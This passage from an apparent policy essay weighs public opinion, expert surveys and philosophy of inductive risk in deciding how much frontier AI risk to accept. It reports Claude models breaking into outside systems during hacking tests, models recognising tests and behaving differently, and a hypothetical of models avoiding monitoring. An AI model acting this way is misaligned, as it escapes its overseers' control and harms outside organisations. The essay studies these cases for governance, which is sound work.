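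Most also think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another September poll, of 1,502 registered voters, only about half said AI was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

Fewer people support stopping altogether. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Even more people support something close to licensing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI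 development", and 9% opposed it.

These majorities are impressive, but they don't separate beliefs from values. Someone who wants AI to slow down might think a disaster is likely, or might think it is very unlikely but see no reason to hurry. The question about safety standards mentioned slower development but didn't specify how much slower, what people would miss out on or how much safer they would be. To set an acceptable-risk threshold, pollsters would have to ask what chance of a disaster people expect and what chance they would accept.

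Few members of the public have been asked about even the first of these numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares estimates of existential risk from a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 with those of AI researchers in 2023. But people who go to a talk about AI risk are unlikely to be typical voters.

People who are concerned about AI also don't necessarily vote on it. In Gold's poll, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 21% put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. An elected politician could ignore most people's views on AI and lose few votes.

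*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a nationally representative American survey, warns that opinion probably varies widely between countries. In a small German survey of 122 people, published in 2023, cybersecurity was the most critical concern, and participants thought AI was unlikely to threaten their careers.

### Are AI experts less worried?

The best direct comparison of expert and public opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, which in 2024 surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published on AI. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the experts were significantly more optimistic than the public about AI's impact, particularly on medical care, the economy and education.

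The public's fear of AI is not necessarily a misjudgment of risk. Someone can be optimistic about AI in schools and hospitals and still fear a rare catastrophe, a risk on which experts themselves disagree widely. Experts may also expect to benefit more from AI than most people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take people's jobs, including his own. He and an AI researcher could agree on every fact about those trucks and still feel very differently about them.

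Navigator Research found a pattern that fits this explanation. Among people worried about their own finances or the national economy, 49% were more anxious than hopeful about AI and 23% were more hopeful. Among people confident about either, 29% were more anxious and 44% more hopeful. People with less to fall back on would be more nervous about a technology that might put them out of work, and explaining that doesn't require Sunstein's shortcuts or Kahan's worldviews.

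### Which theory fits the polls?

If AI had become a cultural battleground, we would expect Democrats and Republicans to disagree sharply about it. The table combines results from the AP-NORC poll, Navigator Research's October poll, and a YouGov poll of 18–21 September reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
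|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC)** | 76% | – | 54% |
| **The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov)** | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| **AI needs more regulation (Navigator)** | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| **More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator)** | 46% | 39% | 34% |

Democrats are more worried on every question, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Cultural cognition would predict that direction, since Republicans tend to be more sympathetic to business and less to regulation. But majorities in both parties think AI is developing too fast and want more regulation, even though President Trump has opposed a slowdown. Climate change is far more divisive. Pew found in 2016 that 79% of liberal Democrats believed human activity was warming the planet, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. Comparing the more ideological wings of each party exaggerates the contrast with AI, but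 probably doesn't explain all of it.

AI could still become more divisive, as climate change has since the early 1990s. If one party makes AI regulation a central cause and the other makes opposing it a test of party loyalty, today's polls will be a poor guide to opinion in 2028.

Sunstein's theory explains some of the recent changes. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in October, while rogue AI agents were in the news. The availability heuristic would predict this rise, but sensible people would also respond this way to learning that AI agents had broken into outside systems. Nobody can show that the public overreacted without knowing how much the news should have worried them.

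The evidence for the affect heuristic is mixed. As the heuristic predicts, frequent AI users are more often hopeful than anxious (40% to 26%), while people who rarely or never use AI are more often anxious than hopeful (58% to 11%). But 57% of people who love AI want more regulation of it. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that Americans and Europeans report concerns about AI even when they acknowledge its benefits. It also warns that averages can hide groups of people who see the risks quite differently, so the heuristic might describe some people well and others badly.

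There is also little sign that a lack of education is behind the anxiety. Navigator Research found that 51% of college-educated women were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 45% of all women. This is only weak evidence against Sunstein, because a degree doesn't guarantee numeracy or knowledge of AI.

So far, the polls fit a widely shared worry better than a cultural conflict. They can't show whether the worry is a mistake, a reasonable response to events or a low tolerance for risk. A better study would measure people's numeracy, worldview, estimate of the danger and tolerance for it, then give them new evidence and measure again to see which of these changed. But *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* cautions that measuring all the important variables in one survey can bias the apparent relationships between them.

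### Whom do people want in charge?

In October, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of the options listed.

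Many people don't trust AI companies or politicians to handle AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

The poll Gold describes seems to suggest something different. Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. But the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and "billionaires in Silicon Valley" is not a neutral description of the alternative. Many people who prefer the public to billionaires might prefer independent experts to both.

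The two results are also compatible. A voter could want the public to decide how much risk to accept and experts to decide whether a model meets that limit. Navigator asked who should "regulate" AI, which could cover both decisions. Respondents could name three entities, so the 48% figure means about half left out independent experts.

Still, a choice democrat can't assume that voters want to make these decisions themselves. Independent experts were the most popular choice by 15 points, and part of their appeal may be that they work for neither the government nor the industry. But outside experts can't block a release unless a legislature gives them that power. Once they had official powers, a budget from Congress and perhaps a chair chosen by the president, some people who had trusted them might stop.

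## How much do experts know about frontier AI risk?

Americans who trust independent experts to regulate AI presumably think those experts know something that voters don't. The epistemic argument for delegation holds only if the experts have such knowledge about the particular decision they would make. In the invented example, the highest estimate of the accident's probability is 100 times the lowest, so at least some of the experts must be badly wrong.

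### How could anyone tell?

A weather forecaster can prove her skill within a few months. If it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts are well calibrated. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Her 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

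The score is almost useless in the invented case, just as five years without the accident would barely help legislators judge a regulator. After one year without the accident, an expert who put its probability at 1 in 1,000 would score 0.000001 and one who put it at 1 in 100,000 would score 0.0000000001, so both would have nearly perfect scores.

Experience doesn't always produce expertise either. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions if their environment is regular enough to learn from and gives them good feedback. Chess players have both advantages, but people who make long-range political forecasts usually don't. In work published in 2005, Philip Tetlock scored thousands of predictions by political experts and found that the experts generally failed to beat simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

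Nobody has learned to predict AI catastrophes by observing a series of them. Experts may still know a lot about smaller questions, such as how often a model tries to escape a test environment. Two weaker signs that they understand catastrophic risk would be agreement among experts who work separately and methods that reliably detect problems that other evidence later confirms.

### A survey of 272 experts

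*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, think tank or government agency, or at least three substantive research contributions. The researchers emailed specialists, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey.

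The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons, see everyone else's without names, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

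The panel estimated the probability that each of the 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe within five years. Assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards, the average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the risks. Assuming they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, it was above 10% for five and at least 5% for all 24. The table gives the averages for four of the risks.

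| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
| **Concentration of power** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Competition between developers or states** | 16.6% | 7% |

The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy and privacy. A wave of fraud that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so these numbers, though alarming, don't mean that the experts expect AI to kill a million people. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year.

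The figures therefore can't replace the estimates in the invented case. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, or 47 times the highest estimate for the invented model, but it covers many kinds of loss from AI systems in general. The estimates for the model cover only one kind of accident with one result.

Averages can also hide what most experts believe. If eight experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and two put it at 50%, the average is 10.8%, far from any of their estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity. Experts' typical expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

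The estimates with safeguards are also hard to apply because the researchers deliberately kept the description of those safeguards short. One expert may have imagined a licensing law and another a few voluntary tests. The fall from 21.5% to 12% suggests that experts think safeguards would help, but it isn't an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

### What does agreement prove?

Expert agreement that lasts through three rounds of a Delphi study deserves some weight, because the rounds give experts a chance to correct answers based on a misread definition and to consider arguments they had overlooked. Anonymity also makes it harder for famous participants to sway the others.

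But after the first round, the experts' answers are no longer independent in the sense the jury theorem requires, because everyone has seen the others' ratings. They may converge because someone made a good argument, because people with unusual views gave way, or because some of those people dropped out. Even in the first round, many experts had probably read the same papers and relied on the same test results. Convergence shows that a view can withstand discussion within the group, but the group may still be wrong.

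Saeri and colleagues reported the spread of expert opinion on the probability of catastrophe without testing for consensus. They did test for consensus on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the middle answer on a five-point scale and more than 60% to match it exactly. Experts often agreed that the public was highly vulnerable and that developers of general-purpose AI were highly responsible. They agreed much less on which risks to worry about. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

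The survey is good evidence that many AI specialists take the risk of large-scale harm before 2030 seriously. It is weaker evidence of how likely that harm is, partly because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts also rated only the risks in their own areas, which they may have chosen because those risks worried them.

### Experts and forecasters

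Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, tend to give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists. In a 2022 tournament, they put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at about 0.01%, while AI experts put it at 0.35%. The Delphi estimates are much higher, but both sets of figures can be reasonable because a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 800 million deaths.

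Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with estimates from forecasting platforms and found them "broadly consistent" to within a factor of ten. This is some reassurance that the panel's estimates weren't extreme. But 1% and 10% are also within a factor of ten of each other, and a government might well accept a 1% risk and reject a 10% one.

Neither the superforecasters nor the specialists have shown that they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that were answered within a year or two, such as whether a government would fall, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented accident. The specialists know more about the technology but have no comparable record.

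Discussion hasn't settled the disagreement about AI risk. In a 2023 project, people worried about AI spent weeks exchanging arguments with sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The project shows how hard it is for intelligent people to argue one another out of their estimates, though it is no guide to what people think of the models of 2026.

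### Two verdicts of "low"

Experts who assess particular models have more evidence than experts who answer a survey, because they can test the models and look at how people use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds. The report rates the risk as low. Anthropic's previous rating was "very low", according to a blog post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

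In October, METR's reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

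Two engineers might similarly agree that a bridge is safe, one because the steel is strong and the other because only bicycles use it. They would stop agreeing once lorries began to use it. If METR is right, Anthropic's low rating could become wrong simply because its next models are more capable.

The doubt about detection is just as serious. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's risk is high, and an assessment method rates 95% of low-risk models "low". If it also rates 80% of high-risk models "low", a "low" rating reduces the regulator's estimate only from 30% to about 27%. If it rates just 10% of high-risk models "low", the estimate falls to about 4%. So the regulator needs to know how often the method misses high risk, and METR's reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's method would catch it.

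Risk is harder to assess if models can recognise tests, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test and differently in real use. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive the company's alignment tests were for this reason. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

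Capabilities are easier to measure, but measuring them is getting harder too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. According to the August blog post, Anthropic's best tests of automated AI research can no longer measure progress. This weakens METR's main reason for calling the misalignment risk low, because that reason depends on knowing what the models can't do.

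Anthropic and METR also both rated as low the separate risk that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for anyone to control. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that looked only at the two ratings would have missed this disagreement, which might matter more than the ratings for deciding what to do next.

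### Learning from incidents

Experts can learn from smaller failures even if they have never seen a catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

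Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found some that the search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Feedback like this can improve expert judgement. Anthropic found an error in its own search, partly because outsiders had asked to see the evidence, and then searched far more widely. But experts can't learn from failures they don't notice, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by its own model. The blog post on the August risk report mentions a longer delay, an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, which led the company to raise one of its risk ratings retrospectively.

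### Who counts as an expert?

The people who know most about a company's models usually work for the company. They can see how it trained the models and what went wrong in internal tests, but they may lose money or their jobs if a release is cancelled. That can make reassuring explanations easier for them to believe, even if they are honest.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange about how Anthropic explained the break-ins. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complained that the company had told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. The configuration mistake was real, so the explanation was partly true, but it was also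 the one that reflected best on the models Anthropic sells.

Outside experts have less to gain from a model's release, but they often depend on the company for evidence. In a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

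Better access hasn't made the evidence public. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a sensible reason if publishing the evidence would speed up a dangerous race. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether they would interpret it the same way.

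Secrecy isn't always such an obstacle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. An expert body with legal powers could demand the same evidence from every company and show it to several competing teams, even if the public never saw it.

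In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where living with or dating the people you audit would generally count as a conflict of interest. METR's harsh comments on Anthropic's report are some evidence that its staff can criticise their friends, but they don't show that people outside this circle would have accepted the rating of "low".

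### A narrow field

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues more broadly that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines the beliefs that there is value in humans becoming posthuman, that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. Few people hold all three. Most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires and millionaires provide much of its funding.

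Cremer and Kemp think these values affect what researchers count as a risk. Under one influential definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, even if people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years. Someone who accepts that definition might consider a permanent ban on advanced AI a catastrophe in itself, while someone who only wants to avoid mass death might consider it a great success.

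Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also criticize the quality of the research. In *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They also argue that nobody can verify or falsify existential risk scenarios, only judge how plausible they are. But they searched for papers in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the tests and incidents of 2026. It also includes only journals indexed in two academic databases, which leaves out a lot of technical work published elsewhere.

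The Delphi panel is only a partial answer to these criticisms. It included specialists in policy, ethics and risk management as well as technical researchers, and it rated risks from inequality and environmental damage as well as weapons, so worry about AI extends beyond a few philosophers in Oxford. But 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Some panellists may also have worked for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, although they answered anonymously.

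### Climate scientists aren't representative either

An obvious reply is that experts don't need to resemble the public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. About a third of the experts it chose to write its latest full assessment were women, and fewer than half came from developing countries, where most people live. Few people would take this as a reason to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

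This reply is correct but incomplete. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but climate scientists can check many of their claims against measurements. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They found that 14 matched the warming that followed, after allowing for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. Such checks make it hard for a biased group to keep getting the temperature wrong without someone noticing.

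AI experts can test some of their claims by experiment. If they say that a safeguard blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon, another team can try to get past it. But nobody can run an experiment to check a claim that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Who works in the field matters more for claims like this, because a shared bias could last for years without any result exposing it.

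### What can experts decide now?

Experts have a better claim to the first decision in the invented case, the risk estimate, than to the other four, but only to parts of it. They can measure whether the model finds software flaws, whether its safeguards resist known attacks and how often it disobeys instructions in tests. They can also describe how the model might kill a million people and rule out some careless estimates of the chance, such as zero. But they can't justify choosing one number between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a panel that published only the average of its members' estimates would make its knowledge look more precise than it is.

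The panel could still make fewer mistakes than voters, most of whom have never seen a safety test. But its advantage is probably much smaller on the chance of a catastrophe than on the safety tests, so that advantage is a weaker reason to give the panel the final word.

None of this evidence gives experts a special claim to make the second decision, which is where to set the acceptable-risk threshold, because a risk estimate can't determine how much risk is acceptable. How hard it is to decide whether the model meets the threshold depends on how the threshold is written. If the rule says a model must not help a novice complete certain steps towards making a biological weapon, experts can apply it by running trials. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the annual chance of the accident is much harder to apply, because the experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

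Experts are well placed to use emergency powers once they know that something has gone wrong. Engineers can recognise that a model has broken into an outside system, and they can disconnect the model without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. But they need fast reporting and access to the company's records, because otherwise the people with the power to stop the model may hear about the break-in seven months late.

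The later review also needs experts, preferably different ones. They could score earlier predictions about common events, such as how often safeguards would fail, and plant known faults in test models to see whether the company's methods find them. After a few years, AI experts would have a track record closer to a weather forecaster's, at least for smaller failures.

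## Can experts decide what level of risk is acceptable?

Even if the experts in the invented case agreed on the probability of the accident, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that risk in return for $50 billion a year.

### Pricing a million deaths

One way to decide is cost-benefit analysis, the method Sunstein wants insulated experts to use. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million or somewhat more. At $10 million a life, the accident would cost $10 trillion. The yearly benefit is 0.5% of that, so the release breaks even if the accident has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. At the experts' highest estimate, 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, a fifth of the benefit, so the release passes the test.

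This calculation treats a million deaths in one accident as exactly a million times as bad as one death. Many people would disagree, because an accident on that scale could wipe out whole towns and leave few people to care for the survivors. If mass death counts ten times as heavily, the accident costs $100 trillion and the release breaks even at a risk of 1 in 2,000. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, twice the benefit, so the release fails the cost-benefit test even though no fact about the model has changed.

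| How the deaths count | Cost of the accident | Break-even yearly probability | Verdict at 1 in 1,000 | Verdict at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$10 million each** | $10 trillion | 1 in 200 | Release | Release |
| **Ten times more heavily** | $100 trillion | 1 in 2,000 | Block | Release |
| **A thousand times more heavily** | $10,000 trillion | 1 in 200,000 | Block | Block |
| **$10 million each, but only the 100,000 deaths at home** | $1 trillion | 1 in 20 | Release | Release |

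Economists could measure part of the extra damage done when many people die at once, such as lost output and later deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, and include it in the total harm. But some people may think that losing a whole community is worse in itself than the same number of scattered deaths, while others may answer that each victim loses just as much however many others die. Knowing how AI models work doesn't help anyone choose between these views. Philosophers have studied the question for longer than AI researchers have, and they disagree about it too.

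The table also leaves out who gets the $50 billion. The verdicts would be the same whether it came as cheaper medicine for everyone or profit for a few shareholders. According to Ziosi and colleagues, cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and it is hard to apply to public goods and to harms that can't be quantified. They note that some AI companies nevertheless weigh risks against benefits in their frameworks.

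### What other industries allow

A panel might try to avoid pricing lives by borrowing a limit from an older industry. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, recommended that nuclear power expose people to no more risk than they normally accept in everyday life. He put this at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Under the British nuclear industry's limit, a risk also becomes unacceptable at that level.

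Suppose all the victims of the invented accident would come from one country of 50 million people. Even at the highest estimate, each resident would have only a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in it each year. That is within the limit but well above the 1 in a million that British regulators call broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, operators must make the risk as low as is "reasonably practicable", so someone still has to weigh extra safety against its cost. If the accident could instead strike anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person's risk would fall to 1 in 8 million and the model would pass comfortably, even though the accident would still kill a million people.

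For this reason, some regulators also limit how often an accident may kill many people at once. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site was intolerable if it exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline sets annual limits of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill at least 10 people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill at least 100, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

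Neither limit was written for a million deaths, and the result of extending them that far depends heavily on the formula. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the British figure becomes 1 in 100 million. Under the Dutch guideline, the permitted probability falls with the square of the number of deaths, so it becomes 1 in a million billion. The release would fail both limits even at the experts' lowest estimate, but the $10 million calculation would allow it even at their highest.

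Officials and engineers mostly chose these numbers, but elected politicians and the public had some part in it. A long public inquiry into a proposed reactor recommended guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk, and the Health and Safety Executive first published them in 1988 and invited comments. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986 after several years of consultation. The president appoints the commission's members and the Senate confirms them.

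Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say that broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts largely produced the American limits. This may overstate how democratic the process was, since few voters have heard of the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. But their contrast with frontier AI is fair. They object that AI companies and safety organisations are now deciding how much risk society should bear, and they cite Starr's view that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr thought that experts making the decision themselves was a sign of an autocratic society. He recommended a limit himself, but others could still accept or reject it.

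### When is the evidence strong enough?

Starr's division of labour assumes that experts can quantify a risk without bringing in their own values. Many scientists think it's acceptable for ethical and political values to influence what scientists study and how governments use the results, but not how scientists judge the evidence. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required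 that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought it high enough.

The problem Rudner described is now known as inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. A regulator who calls a dangerous model safe misses a danger, and one who calls a safe model dangerous raises a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Calling the model safe has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and calling it dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the regulator should call the model safe only if:

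*p* < F / (F + M)

The same test results can reasonably lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the tests leave a 5% probability that a model is dangerous. If missing a danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for calling the model dangerous is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and the regulator should call it safe. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1% and the regulator should call it dangerous.

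The rule comes from the principle that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used that principle to argue against Rudner. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The evidence that it is safe could be strong enough for a vet to give it to a monkey but too weak for a doctor to give it to a child. A scientist who accepts or rejects the claim that the vaccine is safe will mislead one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should instead report the probability that it is safe and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own cut-off.

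In the hypothetical case, experts who followed this advice would report a 5% risk without calling the model "safe". A laboratory could then accept that risk for use on a closed network, while a government could refuse it for a public release.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that someone who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looked little like real science, since physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without giving a probability for each.

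In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks these advisers can't avoid value judgments, for fundamental practical reasons.

### Slides and transcripts

The best evidence against the value-free ideal comes from the stage of research before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and interpreted them differently, so they reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

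A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while calling them all healthy will make it look safer and may leave people exposed to it. Maine drew on an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides when it weakened its water-quality standards. Douglas argues that anyone labelling the slides has to consider which mistake would be worse, because scientists have the same duty as everyone else to think about the consequences of their errors.

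Test results for AI models can be just as ambiguous. Suppose evaluators read 200 transcripts of a model's work. In four, the model clearly tried to avoid monitoring, and in another 16 it may have tried to or may only have misunderstood its instructions. The rate of misbehaviour is 2% if the evaluators count only the clear cases and 10% if they count all 20. If a regulator blocks any model with a rate above 5%, the release depends on how the evaluators classify the 16 unclear cases. Anthropic faced a real choice like this when it had to describe its models' break-ins as the result of a configuration mistake or as evidence of misaligned goals.

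Douglas thinks it often isn't feasible for evaluators to report their uncertainty about each label and carry it through to the final result. Studies of rare diseases, for example, rely on death certificates that are sometimes wrong, and nobody knows exactly how often. An estimate of the uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone must decide whether it is good enough. In Douglas's view, reporting the uncertainty moves the value judgment to an earlier step, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

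Douglas still distinguishes values from evidence, so scientists can't treat wanting dioxin to be harmless as evidence that it is. She also accepts that values may matter little or not at all when the uncertainty is very small. For example, a model that completes every step of an attack in 100 out of 100 trials can carry out that attack, whatever the evaluator thinks about regulation.

### What AI companies choose to test

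Value judgments also determine which dangers experts look for. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) points out that any regulator who classifies systems by risk must first define who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Fry argues that these definitions tend to favour people whose interests already count most.

The companies make similar choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that nine of twelve companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most didn't explain why they had left others out. One exception, the Canadian developer Cohere, excluded nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, among other risks, because it said research into them was often methodologically immature. But weak research is also a reason to test, if missing a danger would be much worse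 than wasting money on unnecessary tests. Cohere in effect chose to risk missing a danger rather than risk wasting that money.

Once a company has chosen which danger to address, it usually sets a capability threshold as a stand-in for risk, because capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a disaster. But Ziosi and colleagues observe that such a threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects outside factors, such as who might want to attack and what else they would need. A model that can help design a virus is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only 50 vetted laboratories can use it, though its capabilities are the same. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that capability tests don't necessarily replace estimates of risk.

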